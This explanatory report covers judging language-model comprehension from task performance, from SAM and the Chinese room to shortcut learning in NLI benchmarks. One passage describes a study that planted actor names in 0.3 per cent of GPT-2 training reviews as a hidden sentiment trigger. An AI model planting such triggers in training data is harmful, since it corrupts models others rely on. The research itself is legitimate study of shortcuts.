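# Using task performance as evidence that a language model understood its input

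## What is being claimed when a model is said to have understood its input?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People commonly judge whether such a program has understood a passage by giving it a task, such as translating the passage, rephrasing it or answering questions about it. The practice is much older than current models. In 1975 a group at Yale University presented SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, a program that processed short stories about everyday outings such as bus rides and restaurant meals. SAM could retell a story at length, summarise it and answer questions about it, and it produced one of its retellings in Chinese as well as English. The group counted all of these as understanding tasks.

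In one of the stories, John goes to a restaurant, where a hostess seats him and gives him a menu. A waiter comes to the table and John orders lobster. The food arrives quickly, and John leaves a large tip before going. Lehnert's 1975 paper on the program's question answering, *What Makes SAM Run?*, prints a session about this story and explains where the answers came from.

| Question | SAM's answer | How the program found it |
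|---|---|---|
| Why did John go to a restaurant? | So John could eat. | Going there is a step towards the main goal of a restaurant visit, so the program gave that goal. |
| Did the waiter give John a menu? | No, the hostess gave John a menu. | Customers always get a menu, but the giver varies, so the program took the question to be about the giver. |
| What happened when the hostess gave John a menu? | John read it, and the waiter saw him and went over. | The program listed the events from that point up to the next one the story mentions. |
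| Why did John pay the bill? | So he could leave. | The meal is over by then, so the program gave the next step in the visit. |

The story doesn't mention a bill, or John reading the menu or eating anything. SAM supplied these events from a script, a stored outline of what normally happens in a restaurant. It matched each sentence to an event in the script, filled in the expected events between them, and linked everything into a chain of causes and effects. SAM produced all its outputs, including the Chinese, from that one representation of the story. SAM's developers could point to this chain as its understanding of the lobster story.

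SAM's achievement was narrow, since it had only three regular scripts (bus, subway, restaurant), all written by hand. One may well doubt that this deserves the word "understanding". The best-known expression of that doubt is John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment about a person who answers Chinese questions from a rule book without knowing Chinese. But people did know how SAM produced its answers.

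### What a language model does with a text

Nobody built a story representation into a modern language model. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Each number stands for a vector, a list of numbers whose values are learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, where each token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier.

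The numbers the model computes while processing its input are its activations. The final step turns them into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training consists mostly of adjusting billions of parameters to improve these predictions over a huge quantity of text. Further rounds teach the model to follow instructions and to give the kind of reply that human raters prefer.

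So the designers specified the arithmetic, and training determined what the numbers represent, if they represent anything. Keller and Eisenmann point out that researchers understand the hardware and the algorithm well but still cannot predict what a model will be able to do from its training objective, data and architecture. Whether training has produced something that serves the same function as SAM's event chain is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may vary by model and task.

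The answer also depends on which system the question is about. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates the trained model from the product around it, which may search the web, call other programs or store notes from earlier conversations. If a product finds and returns a published translation of a poem, the output is useful but is not evidence that the model processed the poem's meaning.

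### Tasks that stand in for understanding

With no structure to point to, people usually rely on the outputs as evidence. A proxy task is a task, such as translation or question answering, on which a good score is taken as a sign of comprehension. Language technology has long relied on such tasks. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis on tests of whether a system can tell which expressions refer to the same thing, the field has studied understanding largely through tasks that researchers believe require it. In the abstract of *Human and Computational Question Answering* (1977), Lehnert herself called answering questions about a text "the strongest possible demonstration of text comprehension".

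However, she was writing about a kind of system whose internal workings she could read. Her statement rested on a view of comprehension that Golden, Rumelhart and colleagues describe as a popular hypothesis in psychology. On this view, a reader builds an internal representation of the text, consistent with what the reader knows of the world, and then uses it to recall, summarise or answer questions. Comprehension then consists in having the representation, and the answers are evidence of it.

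The same reasoning is now used to draw conclusions about language models, but without internals that people can read. Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2024), in *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*, gave GPT-4, a leading model at the time, eleven short stories from a clinical test of discourse comprehension. The test's owners keep the stories private, so they were probably not in the model's training data. Each story came with eight yes-or-no questions, half about things the story stated and half about things it only implied. GPT-4 answered 82 of the 88 questions correctly (93 per cent) and gave a neutral reply to the other six, for instance that the story did not specify. Forty adults without brain damage had also scored 93 per cent in an earlier study. Shultz and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 understood the stories.

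They may be right, but they too define comprehension as building representations of a text at several levels, and they measured answers. Inferring the representations from the answers takes a further argument, and the strength of that argument depends on what the word "understood" is supposed to add.

### Four claims about one sentence

Suppose someone gives a model a sentence from SAM's story, "The hostess gave John a menu", and asks who handed over the menu. The model replies, "The hostess." At least four claims could be made about this reply, each stronger than the last.

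The weakest claim is that the model's reply is correct. Anyone who knows English can check this, but the claim doesn't cover how the model produced the reply. A program that picked one of the two people at random would be correct half the time.

A stronger claim is that the reply depended on the relevant content of the sentence, which is a claim about how the model would have replied to other inputs. If the sentence had been "John gave the hostess a menu", the reply would have changed to "John". If only the wording had changed, as in "John got his menu from the hostess", the reply would have stayed the same. Both conditions are needed, because a program that always names the first person in the sentence would answer "John" in both cases and so meet only the first.

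A stronger claim still is that internal states carrying this content produced the reply. This means that a pattern in the activations marks the hostess as giver and John as receiver, and that the reply came from that pattern. A reply can depend on who gave what to whom without any such pattern. An impossibly large table that paired every sentence with its correct reply would give the right reply to every variant, but nothing in it would represent the giver or the receiver. The claim about internal states also predicts that if someone altered the pattern to mark John as the giver, and left the sentence alone, the reply should change to "John".

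The standard illustration is Othello-GPT, a small model described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Researchers trained it only on sequences of moves in the game of Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could still recover the position of the pieces from its activations, and when they edited that internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, 2025) takes this as proof that the model relies on its representation of the board and does more than continue a string of moves. A paragraph of English is a much harder case than Othello, which is a small and orderly domain.

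The strongest claim is that the model understands the sentence as a person does. A person who reads it has probably held a menu, has been hungry, and can connect "hostess" to people they have met. Philosophers call this connection between words and things outside language "grounding", and some would add that understanding involves conscious experience.

This report is about the two middle claims. Together they make up the "comprehension claim" that a model's output depended on what its input means, through internal states that carry that meaning. A rival explanation is any way the model could produce the same outputs without comprehending the input, such as by naming the first person mentioned in the sentence.

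The claim that a model has full human understanding needs a different kind of argument, because someone can accept everything in the comprehension claim and still deny that the model has such understanding. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on what various sciences mean by "representation", reports that many researchers hold that language models do not genuinely understand language, even though the models may have internal states that respond to it, reprocess it and help cause the output. Altering activations cannot settle whether a word needs a link to perception to have meaning, because the answer depends on what meaning is, and researchers disagree about that. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

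### An input, a concept, a domain, a language

The comprehension claim is also narrow in that it concerns one input on one occasion. "The model understood this contract" and "the model understands contract law" are different claims that rest on different evidence. People often infer the second from the first, or infer from a good translation from Finnish that the model understands Finnish.

To understand a concept such as giving, a model would have to handle it across many sentences, including odd ones. To understand a domain, it would need to know how the facts in that domain relate to one another, and most of those facts are missing from any single input. Understanding a language is broader still. A model could process the menu sentence correctly and still make mistakes about gifts in a will. The reverse often happens with people, as when a fluent reader who knows a lot about restaurants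 misreads a sentence.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned in training who a celebrity's parent is may fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Models easily reverse such facts when they appear in the input. A model can therefore fail a test of what it has stored and pass a test of how it handles the text in front of it, without the two results contradicting each other.

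Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, make a similar distinction for evidence from inside a model. Tracing how a model arrived at one medical suggestion can justify trust in that type of diagnosis for that type of case, but not in the model's medical judgments in general. Anyone who claims that a model understands a domain should say which cases and conditions of use the claim covers.

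### Whether the word fits models at all

Some people think the whole vocabulary is a mistake. Queloz and Beckmann sort the debate into three camps.

The "anthropomorphisers" freely apply words like "understand" to models. Queloz and Beckmann include in this group the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever; Sébastien Bubeck and his co-authors, who wrote of "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4; and several researchers with a detailed theory of why the word fits. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and text is full of those relations. People have concepts of quarks and prime numbers, though few have perceived either. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a speaker can refer to Peano without having met him, by belonging to a community that uses the name, and that models may inherit reference from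 our texts in a similar way.

The "deflationists" want to describe language models only in statistical and mathematical terms. They include Noam Chomsky, Murray Shanahan, Gary Marcus, Luciano Floridi and Emily Bender, whose phrase "stochastic parrots" became the camp's slogan. In a thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps the cable between two castaways on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages and starts to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other castaway asks for help against a bear, it cannot help because it has no experience of the things the messages refer to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a harsher view from Goddu and colleagues, who call it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit these systems with even part of human knowledge, because doing so misleads people about the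 technology's limits.

The octopus argument applies less well to recent systems than to the ones Bender and Koller had in mind. Many models now take in images and sound, as van Duijn and colleagues note, and a model that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets some feedback from the world on the word "delete", although mostly as more text. The argument was also aimed at grounded, human-like meaning, so it does not rule out that a model's reply depended on who gave the menu to whom. Lin makes a related point against both camps, arguing that models can be highly competent at tasks without having human-like minds, so we should describe what a system can reliably do and stop treating fluent style as a sign of beliefs or desires.

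The third camp, the "indifferentists", holds that only outputs matter, so if a translation is good, it makes no difference how the model produced it. Queloz and Beckmann say that people act on this view more often than they defend it in print, and name the philosopher Maya Krishnan and the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini as exceptions.

Their reply to it, which they also direct at the deflationists, starts with a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's unexpected diagnosis of a puzzling patient. A mathematical description of the model does not help her, because it fits good and absurd diagnoses equally well. She could call the process pattern-matching, but then she needs to know whether the patterns follow the causes of the disease or only the way people write about it. A score of 95 per cent on a medical benchmark would not be enough, because another model could get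 the same score by relying on superficial cues. She could look at the model's record on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on what is wrong with the patient, which is what she is trying to find out.

That leaves the process behind the answer. She can ask whether the diagnosis would change if the relevant facts changed, whether it would survive a change in irrelevant ones, and whether it fits with what the model says about the course and treatment of the disease. Philosophers have offered each of these as an account of what understanding is. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who has to sort trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones brings the notion of understanding back, whatever they choose to call it. (Their own definition ties it to reliable internal machinery that controls the output.)

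This seems right for the doctor, but not for every user. Someone who asks a model for a mathematical proof and runs the result through a proof checker needs no opinion on what the model understood, and neither does a translator who knows both languages and reads every line. The indifferentist has a point wherever checking is easy. The argument applies when a person must rely on an output they cannot check, as people usually must when they read a translation from a language they do not know. A deflationist can also accept the whole argument and still refuse to say the model understood, since distinguishing good pattern-matching from bad commits nobody to claims about grounding or experience. The doctor still needs something close to the comprehension claim, because she needs to know that the diagnosis depended on what her notes say about this patient. She also needs the model's medical knowledge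 to be sound, which a careful reading of her notes would not guarantee.

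## Can correct output alone tell us anything about how it was produced?

The doctor with the puzzling patient wants to know how the model reached its diagnosis, but she usually sees only its answers. Two well-known arguments from around 1980 hold that answers alone, however good, are never enough to show understanding. Each describes something that gives all the right answers but, according to the argument's inventor, understands nothing.

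### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responds to the Yale group that built SAM. One of his examples is a story about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say that he didn't, and the Yale programs could answer such questions too. Searle wanted to show that the programs did so without understanding the story.

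He imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

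1. If running the right program is enough to understand Chinese, then anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough.

Good answers are not enough either, since the room gives those as well.

According to the most common objection, known as the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and notes does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. A defender can say that the man's head would then hold two systems, one of which does understand. Searle replied that the only reason to believe this is that the answers are good, and whether good answers show understanding is the point in dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's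 *Chinese Room Argument* calls the debate inconclusive.

Searle's Chinese room matters less for the comprehension claim than one might expect. Searle argues that no set of formal rules could amount to understanding, whatever the method. He says explicitly that his point is not that two machines can give the same answers by different methods. If the man in the room follows SAM's rules, his notes will contain SAM's chain of events, and if someone secretly swapped the hostess and John in those notes, his answers would change to match. The room could meet every requirement of the comprehension claim, and Searle would still say that nobody in it understands the story.

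### Block's lookup table

A year later the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that does use a different method. His target was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that would fit into an hour of typing and in which one side's remarks are sensible. They might do this by working out what his fictional Aunt Bertha would say. The machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next line. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since even a clever pun would have been thought of by one of the programmers.

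His argument runs as follows:

1. The machine has a sensible reply to anything that anyone could type within the hour.
2. A machine that only looks up stored replies is not intelligent.
3. So the ability to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how the replies come about.

Block's argument is much stronger than pointing out that a program might pass a test by luck, because his machine would also have done well on all the questions the judge didn't ask. The machine fails only the comprehension claim's condition about internal states.

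The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it would be too large to build. Block himself assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That is a fair reply when the target is a definition, but someone who wants to know whether a particular model worked out who gave John the menu is asking about a program on real hardware, and can ignore machines that could not exist.

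### What storage limits rule out

The computer scientist Hector Levesque based his 2009 reply to Searle, *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, on this point. He replaced Searle's Chinese room with one where people pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and a man who cannot add uses a book to produce the sums. Anyone can work out what that book would have to contain.

Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on, twenty levels deep. The man uses each number in the list to choose the next division, then copies out the sum printed at the end. Levesque agrees that this man is not adding. But Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about 10¹⁰⁰ (the usual estimate is around 10⁸⁰). A partial book with 10²⁰ entries, about the most anyone could store at the time, would cover one list in every 10¹⁸⁰,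 so it would fail on practically any list chosen at random.

Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for using it. The man starts with the right-hand column and uses the table to add each digit to a running total. He writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest into the next column. After ten columns he has the answer. He may not know that the marks on the paper are numbers, but Levesque says he is adding, since children learn to add in much the same way.

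Levesque argues that if the man gives the correct sum for every list without outside help, he cannot be looking up the answers. The man must take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. Levesque counts any method that does this and extends easily to other lists as addition. He thinks an unrestricted conversation in Chinese is far more complex than summing a list of numbers, so it should be even harder to fake.

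Two years earlier, Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, had applied similar reasoning to conversation. He first considers how likely a program is to pass by luck. Suppose it can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible messages, and a judge picks *k* messages at random. The chance that the program replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred messages and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. The replies a judge sees are therefore evidence of how the program would reply to other messages.

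He then turns to storage. A table that covers even half of the possible messages must grow exponentially with their length. Shieber generously estimates that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit per character, so a table would exceed that capacity once messages reached about 670 characters, which is some 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if his estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would still be less than five minutes of speech.

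Block had anticipated the appeal to limits. He said that anyone who makes it has accepted his conclusion, because a limit on storage is a condition on what happens inside the machine. He is right about that, but we can still use outputs to learn about what happens inside. Levesque and Shieber show that outputs can at least rule out a pure lookup table.

Arguments that a machine isn't using a lookup table show much less about what it does instead. Shieber says that he has only defeated Block's objection, and that another might succeed. To conclude that the machine is intelligent, he also needs the premise that anything able to converse sensibly without storing its replies is intelligent, and he does not argue for it. Levesque can draw the corresponding conclusion about sums because addition has an exact definition, and any method that gets every sum right counts as addition. He admits that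 about the Chinese book "we can only wave our hands".

Block also suggested a machine that would escape both arguments. People misread things, get bored and change the subject, so a machine that only has to do as well as most people could combine a modest stock of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA might ask what else came to mind about their father. In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) accepted that simple tricks can produce a good imitation of question answering, and argued that AI research should study what the behaviour depends on.

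The length of the task also matters. Levesque describes a Book C that relies on a device storing the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. To add twenty numbers, the man must use the device repeatedly and keep track of the carries, which Levesque counts as adding. If the list had only two numbers, the device would give the answer in one step and the man would not be adding. Some methods can therefore pass a test with short, predictable items but would fail a longer one.

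Both arguments also assume that nobody outside is helping. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once in the same way. He also warns about "cooked" demonstrations, where the questioner sticks to topics that she knows the program can handle. The conversation looks impressive to onlookers, but its questions are not a random sample. A few published examples of a model's best answers have the same weakness.

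### A new proof

Language models cannot store every answer, but they are trained on a large share of what people have published, which may include the answer to a particular question. One way to rule this out is to ask for something that nobody has written down.

In December 2026 Anthropic released a solution, found by one of its Claude models, to the decades-old invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation of complex vectors maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions. Claude proved that it does not by constructing a transformation of a Hilbert space (an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles) that maps no closed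 subspace into itself except the zero subspace and the whole space.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the proof passed three proof checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement is the Hilbert-space problem, not the easier Banach-space version, which mathematicians solved in the 1980s. Two preprints from 2023 had claimed the opposite, so a model that repeated them would have got the answer wrong.

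Each solution has to be checked individually to see whether it is new. *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. A proof checker would have accepted a correct proof of one of those 14 as readily as a new proof.

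If a result is new, the model did not copy it whole, but the proof doesn't show how the model found it. A proof checker tests whether each step follows from the ones before, so it accepts a valid proof whether the model adapted an older construction or made thousands of failed attempts first. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an AI solution from July to a problem dating from 1939. Mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, but the caption to the article's picture raises the question of how much it is worth "if you can't understand how the AI solved this". For another of Claude's results that year, Anthropic published the model's account of how it got there and detailed transcripts of its work, separately from the proof. Those documents are evidence of how the model found the result, and they need to be assessed as evidence.

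### Weighing a score as evidence

Searle and Block ask whether good answers prove understanding. The doctor has a more modest question, which is how far the answers should change her mind. There is a standard formula for this:

**posterior odds = prior odds × P(success | comprehension) / P(success | rival)**

The odds are the probability that the model comprehended its input divided by the probability that the rival explanation is true. The prior odds are the odds before seeing the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. P(success | comprehension) is the probability of the observed result if the model comprehended the input, and P(success | rival) is the probability of the same result if the rival explanation is true. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second.

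A system that looked up its answers in a complete table would be at least as likely to succeed as one that understood the questions, so Block is right that no number of correct answers is evidence against such a table. We can rule it out before seeing any answers, because no actual machine could store it. A table that covered only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs would fail on almost any random sample of them, so success on such a sample is evidence against it.

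Suppose a test has 100 short texts like "The hostess gave John a menu". Each mentions two people, and the model must choose which of them did the giving. It gets 95 right. Suppose also that a model which comprehends these texts gets each item right with probability 0.95, since even a careful reader slips. The rival sees only the two answer options, never the text or the question, and is right 56 per cent of the time because some options look likelier than others. Each right answer then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.56, or about 1.7. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.05/0.44, or about 0.11. For the whole test the likelihood ratio is

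(0.95/0.56)⁹⁵ × (0.05/0.44)⁵ ≈ 10¹⁷

Someone who initially thought the rival explanation was a million times more likely than comprehension should now think comprehension is a hundred billion times more likely.

But suppose every item happened to mention the giver first. A model could then use the shortcut of naming the first person in the text. If it makes mistakes as often as the comprehending model, it also gets each item right with probability 0.95. Every answer, right or wrong, then multiplies the odds by 1, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many items the test has.

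Together, the two results mean that a test score can nearly rule out one rival explanation and still leave comprehension less likely than the other. Suppose someone initially gives comprehension a probability of 10 per cent, the options-only rival 60 per cent and the shortcut 30 per cent. The test all but eliminates the options-only rival, and its share passes to the other two in proportion to their initial probabilities. She ends up at about 25 per cent for comprehension and 75 per cent for the shortcut.

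### Items on which the explanations disagree

She needs a diagnostic item, which is a test item on which comprehension and a named rival explanation predict different outputs. "John got his menu from the hostess" is one. A model that comprehends it will answer "the hostess" with probability 0.95. A model that names the first person will answer "John", and will say "the hostess" only when it slips, with probability 0.05. A right answer therefore multiplies the odds by 19, and a wrong one divides them by 19. Here is what five such items would do to her odds of 1 to 3:

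| Right answers out of five | Likelihood ratio | Comprehension against the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 2.5 million | about 825,000 to 1 |
| 4 | 6,859 | about 2,300 to 1 |
| 3 | 19 | about 6 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/19 | 1 to 57 |

Five well-chosen items can settle how a model produced its answers when a million ordinary ones could not. The exact figures are less reliable than the comparison, because the calculation treats the items as independent, and five copies of one sentence with the names changed provide little more evidence than one. The calculation also assumes that the model handles every item in the same way, so a score is weak evidence about any single input that the model processed differently from the rest.

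A diagnostic item also works only against the rival method it was designed to rule out. A rule that picks whoever comes before "gave" or after "from" gets both menu sentences right. To rule it out, the tester needs a sentence such as "The hostess gave way, and John handed her a menu", where the rule would wrongly pick the hostess. Each new kind of item eliminates more rules, and the remaining ones are more complicated. Eventually the simplest method that still gets everything right may be to work out who gave what to whom, much as the simplest way to get all the sums right is to add. For ordinary language, nobody can say in advance how many kinds of item that would take.

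Some pairs of explanations cannot be distinguished by any test item. Levesque's Book D works like Book B, except that it has a hundred-by-hundred table and takes the columns two at a time. Both books give the same sum for every list. To find out which one the man has memorised, someone would have to watch him work or wait for him to make a mistake.

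## How can a model succeed without using what the input means?

A model can succeed by using a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test items but fails when an incidental regularity is removed from them. For example, a model that always names the first person in the text will do well if that person is usually the answer. Shortcuts are common in machine learning, and researchers often find them in systems whose test scores had looked excellent.

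In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using location.

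Researchers usually test a system on a random part of the data that they held back during training. This test data comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same regularities. The shortcut and the intended rule therefore give the same answers on both, and differ only on data that someone collected or built in another way. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

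### Clues from the people who wrote the test

The main historical case for language is natural language inference (NLI). A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must say whether the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction), given the premise. NLI once looked like an ideal proxy task for understanding. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) cites one researcher's view that solving it perfectly would take human-level understanding of language.

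The NLI datasets SNLI and MultiNLI each contain hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs. Crowd workers produced the pairs by reading a premise and writing one hypothesis for each label. The SNLI instructions included a worked example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found habits similar to those in the example throughout the workers' own sentences.

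| Label | Hypothesis in the instructions | Habit in the workers' hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Replace a specific word with a general one |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Add a purpose or a cause |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Use a negation, or an activity such as sleeping that rules out most others |

Gururangan and colleagues then ran a partial-input test, which withholds part of the input and measures how well the task can still be done. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67 per cent of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34 per cent for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 54 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the same baseline.

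Poliak and colleagues tried a similar classifier on ten datasets, and on six of them it did better than always guessing the most common label. On a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, it scored 87 per cent, while the best published system, which received both sentences, scored 81. On the other four datasets, it did no better than guessing the most common label. The weakness therefore comes from how people built particular datasets rather than from the task itself.

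To test how much full NLI systems relied on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93 per cent on the easy items and 73 per cent on the hard ones. They concluded that the systems relied heavily on the clues. But a system that only reproduced the classifier's guesses would have scored zero on the hard items, so the best system must have used something more. It probably used the premise, though it may also have used subtler clues in the hypotheses.

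Cleaning up a dataset afterwards is difficult. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains the word "no", "no" becomes a sign that the answer is not contradiction. Having language models write NLI items doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on those items. Classifiers trained on one model's items did much better on other models' items than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing has some patterns in common.

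### A shortcut that uses both sentences

Testing a model without the premise cannot detect a shortcut that uses the premise. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a system could get this right by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 pairs in MultiNLI's training data for which this rule gives the correct answer and only 261 for which it doesn't.

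"Right for the Wrong Reasons: Diagnosing Syntactic Heuristics in Natural Language Inference" introduced a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether natural language inference (NLI) systems had learned the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, or one of two narrower versions of that rule. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The words of the hypothesis always appear in the premise, but in half the pairs the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The paper reports results for four systems, including BERT, the leading model on the task at the time. BERT scored 84 per cent on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS it got at least 95 per cent of the entailed pairs right for each version of the rule, but at most 16 per cent of the non-entailed pairs, where guessing would have scored 50.

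Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but they did not lean towards "entailment". They scored 75 per cent on the entailed pairs and 77 per cent on the others. Three annotators with training in linguistics averaged 97 per cent.

More recent models have done better, though not all. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight general-purpose language models on HANS items without training them on the task. The table shows accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, where each rule gives the wrong answer.

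| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Example where the rule fails | BERT | Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 16% | 42% | 100% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 4% | 6% | 74% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 16% | 1% | 80% |

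GPT-4 averages about 85 per cent over the three rows, which is better than the crowd workers did. Larger models did not always do better. When Yuan and colleagues put three solved examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered "entailment" to nearly everything. All these models are now old, and a high HANS score from a current model would be harder to interpret because the test has been public since 2019.

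McCoy and colleagues showed that such a score can mislead. They added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data, and its accuracy rose to about 100 per cent on every part of HANS. Then they repeated the training without certain types of sentence. In one run, the added pairs included passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did. BERT then misclassified every pair in which a passive sentence did entail the hypothesis, though it had classified them all correctly before the extra training. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

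### A shortcut planted on purpose

With ordinary data, researchers have to guess which regularities a model might have picked up. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, avoided guessing by adding a regularity to the data themselves. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted the name of one of two actors into 0.3 per cent of about 25,000 training reviews. The "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and the "bad" actor only in negative ones. They then put the names into test reviews and measured how often the model still classified them correctly.

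| Test reviews | Original actor | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

When 1 per cent of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor in it. When each name appeared in only 0.1 per cent of the reviews and matched the sentiment 80 per cent of the time, the wrong actor still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

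The model with the 0.3 per cent shortcut had also learned something about sentiment, since it correctly classified 77 per cent of the reviews with their original actors. It still classified just over half of the positive reviews correctly when they contained the "bad" actor's name. So the name and the rest of the review both affected its answers. Eshuijs and colleagues traced part of the name's influence to a few components of the network. When they copied the activations that the "bad" actor's name produced in these components into a run with a neutral name, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83 to 72 per cent, compared with 64 per cent when the reviews contained the "bad" name.

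Queloz and Beckmann regard such mixtures as normal in language models, where many mechanisms of uneven quality run in parallel and reinforce or outweigh one another. If they are right, a model may both use a shortcut and understand the text, to a degree that varies with the input, so it may be a mistake to ask which of the two it does.

### Test items seen in training

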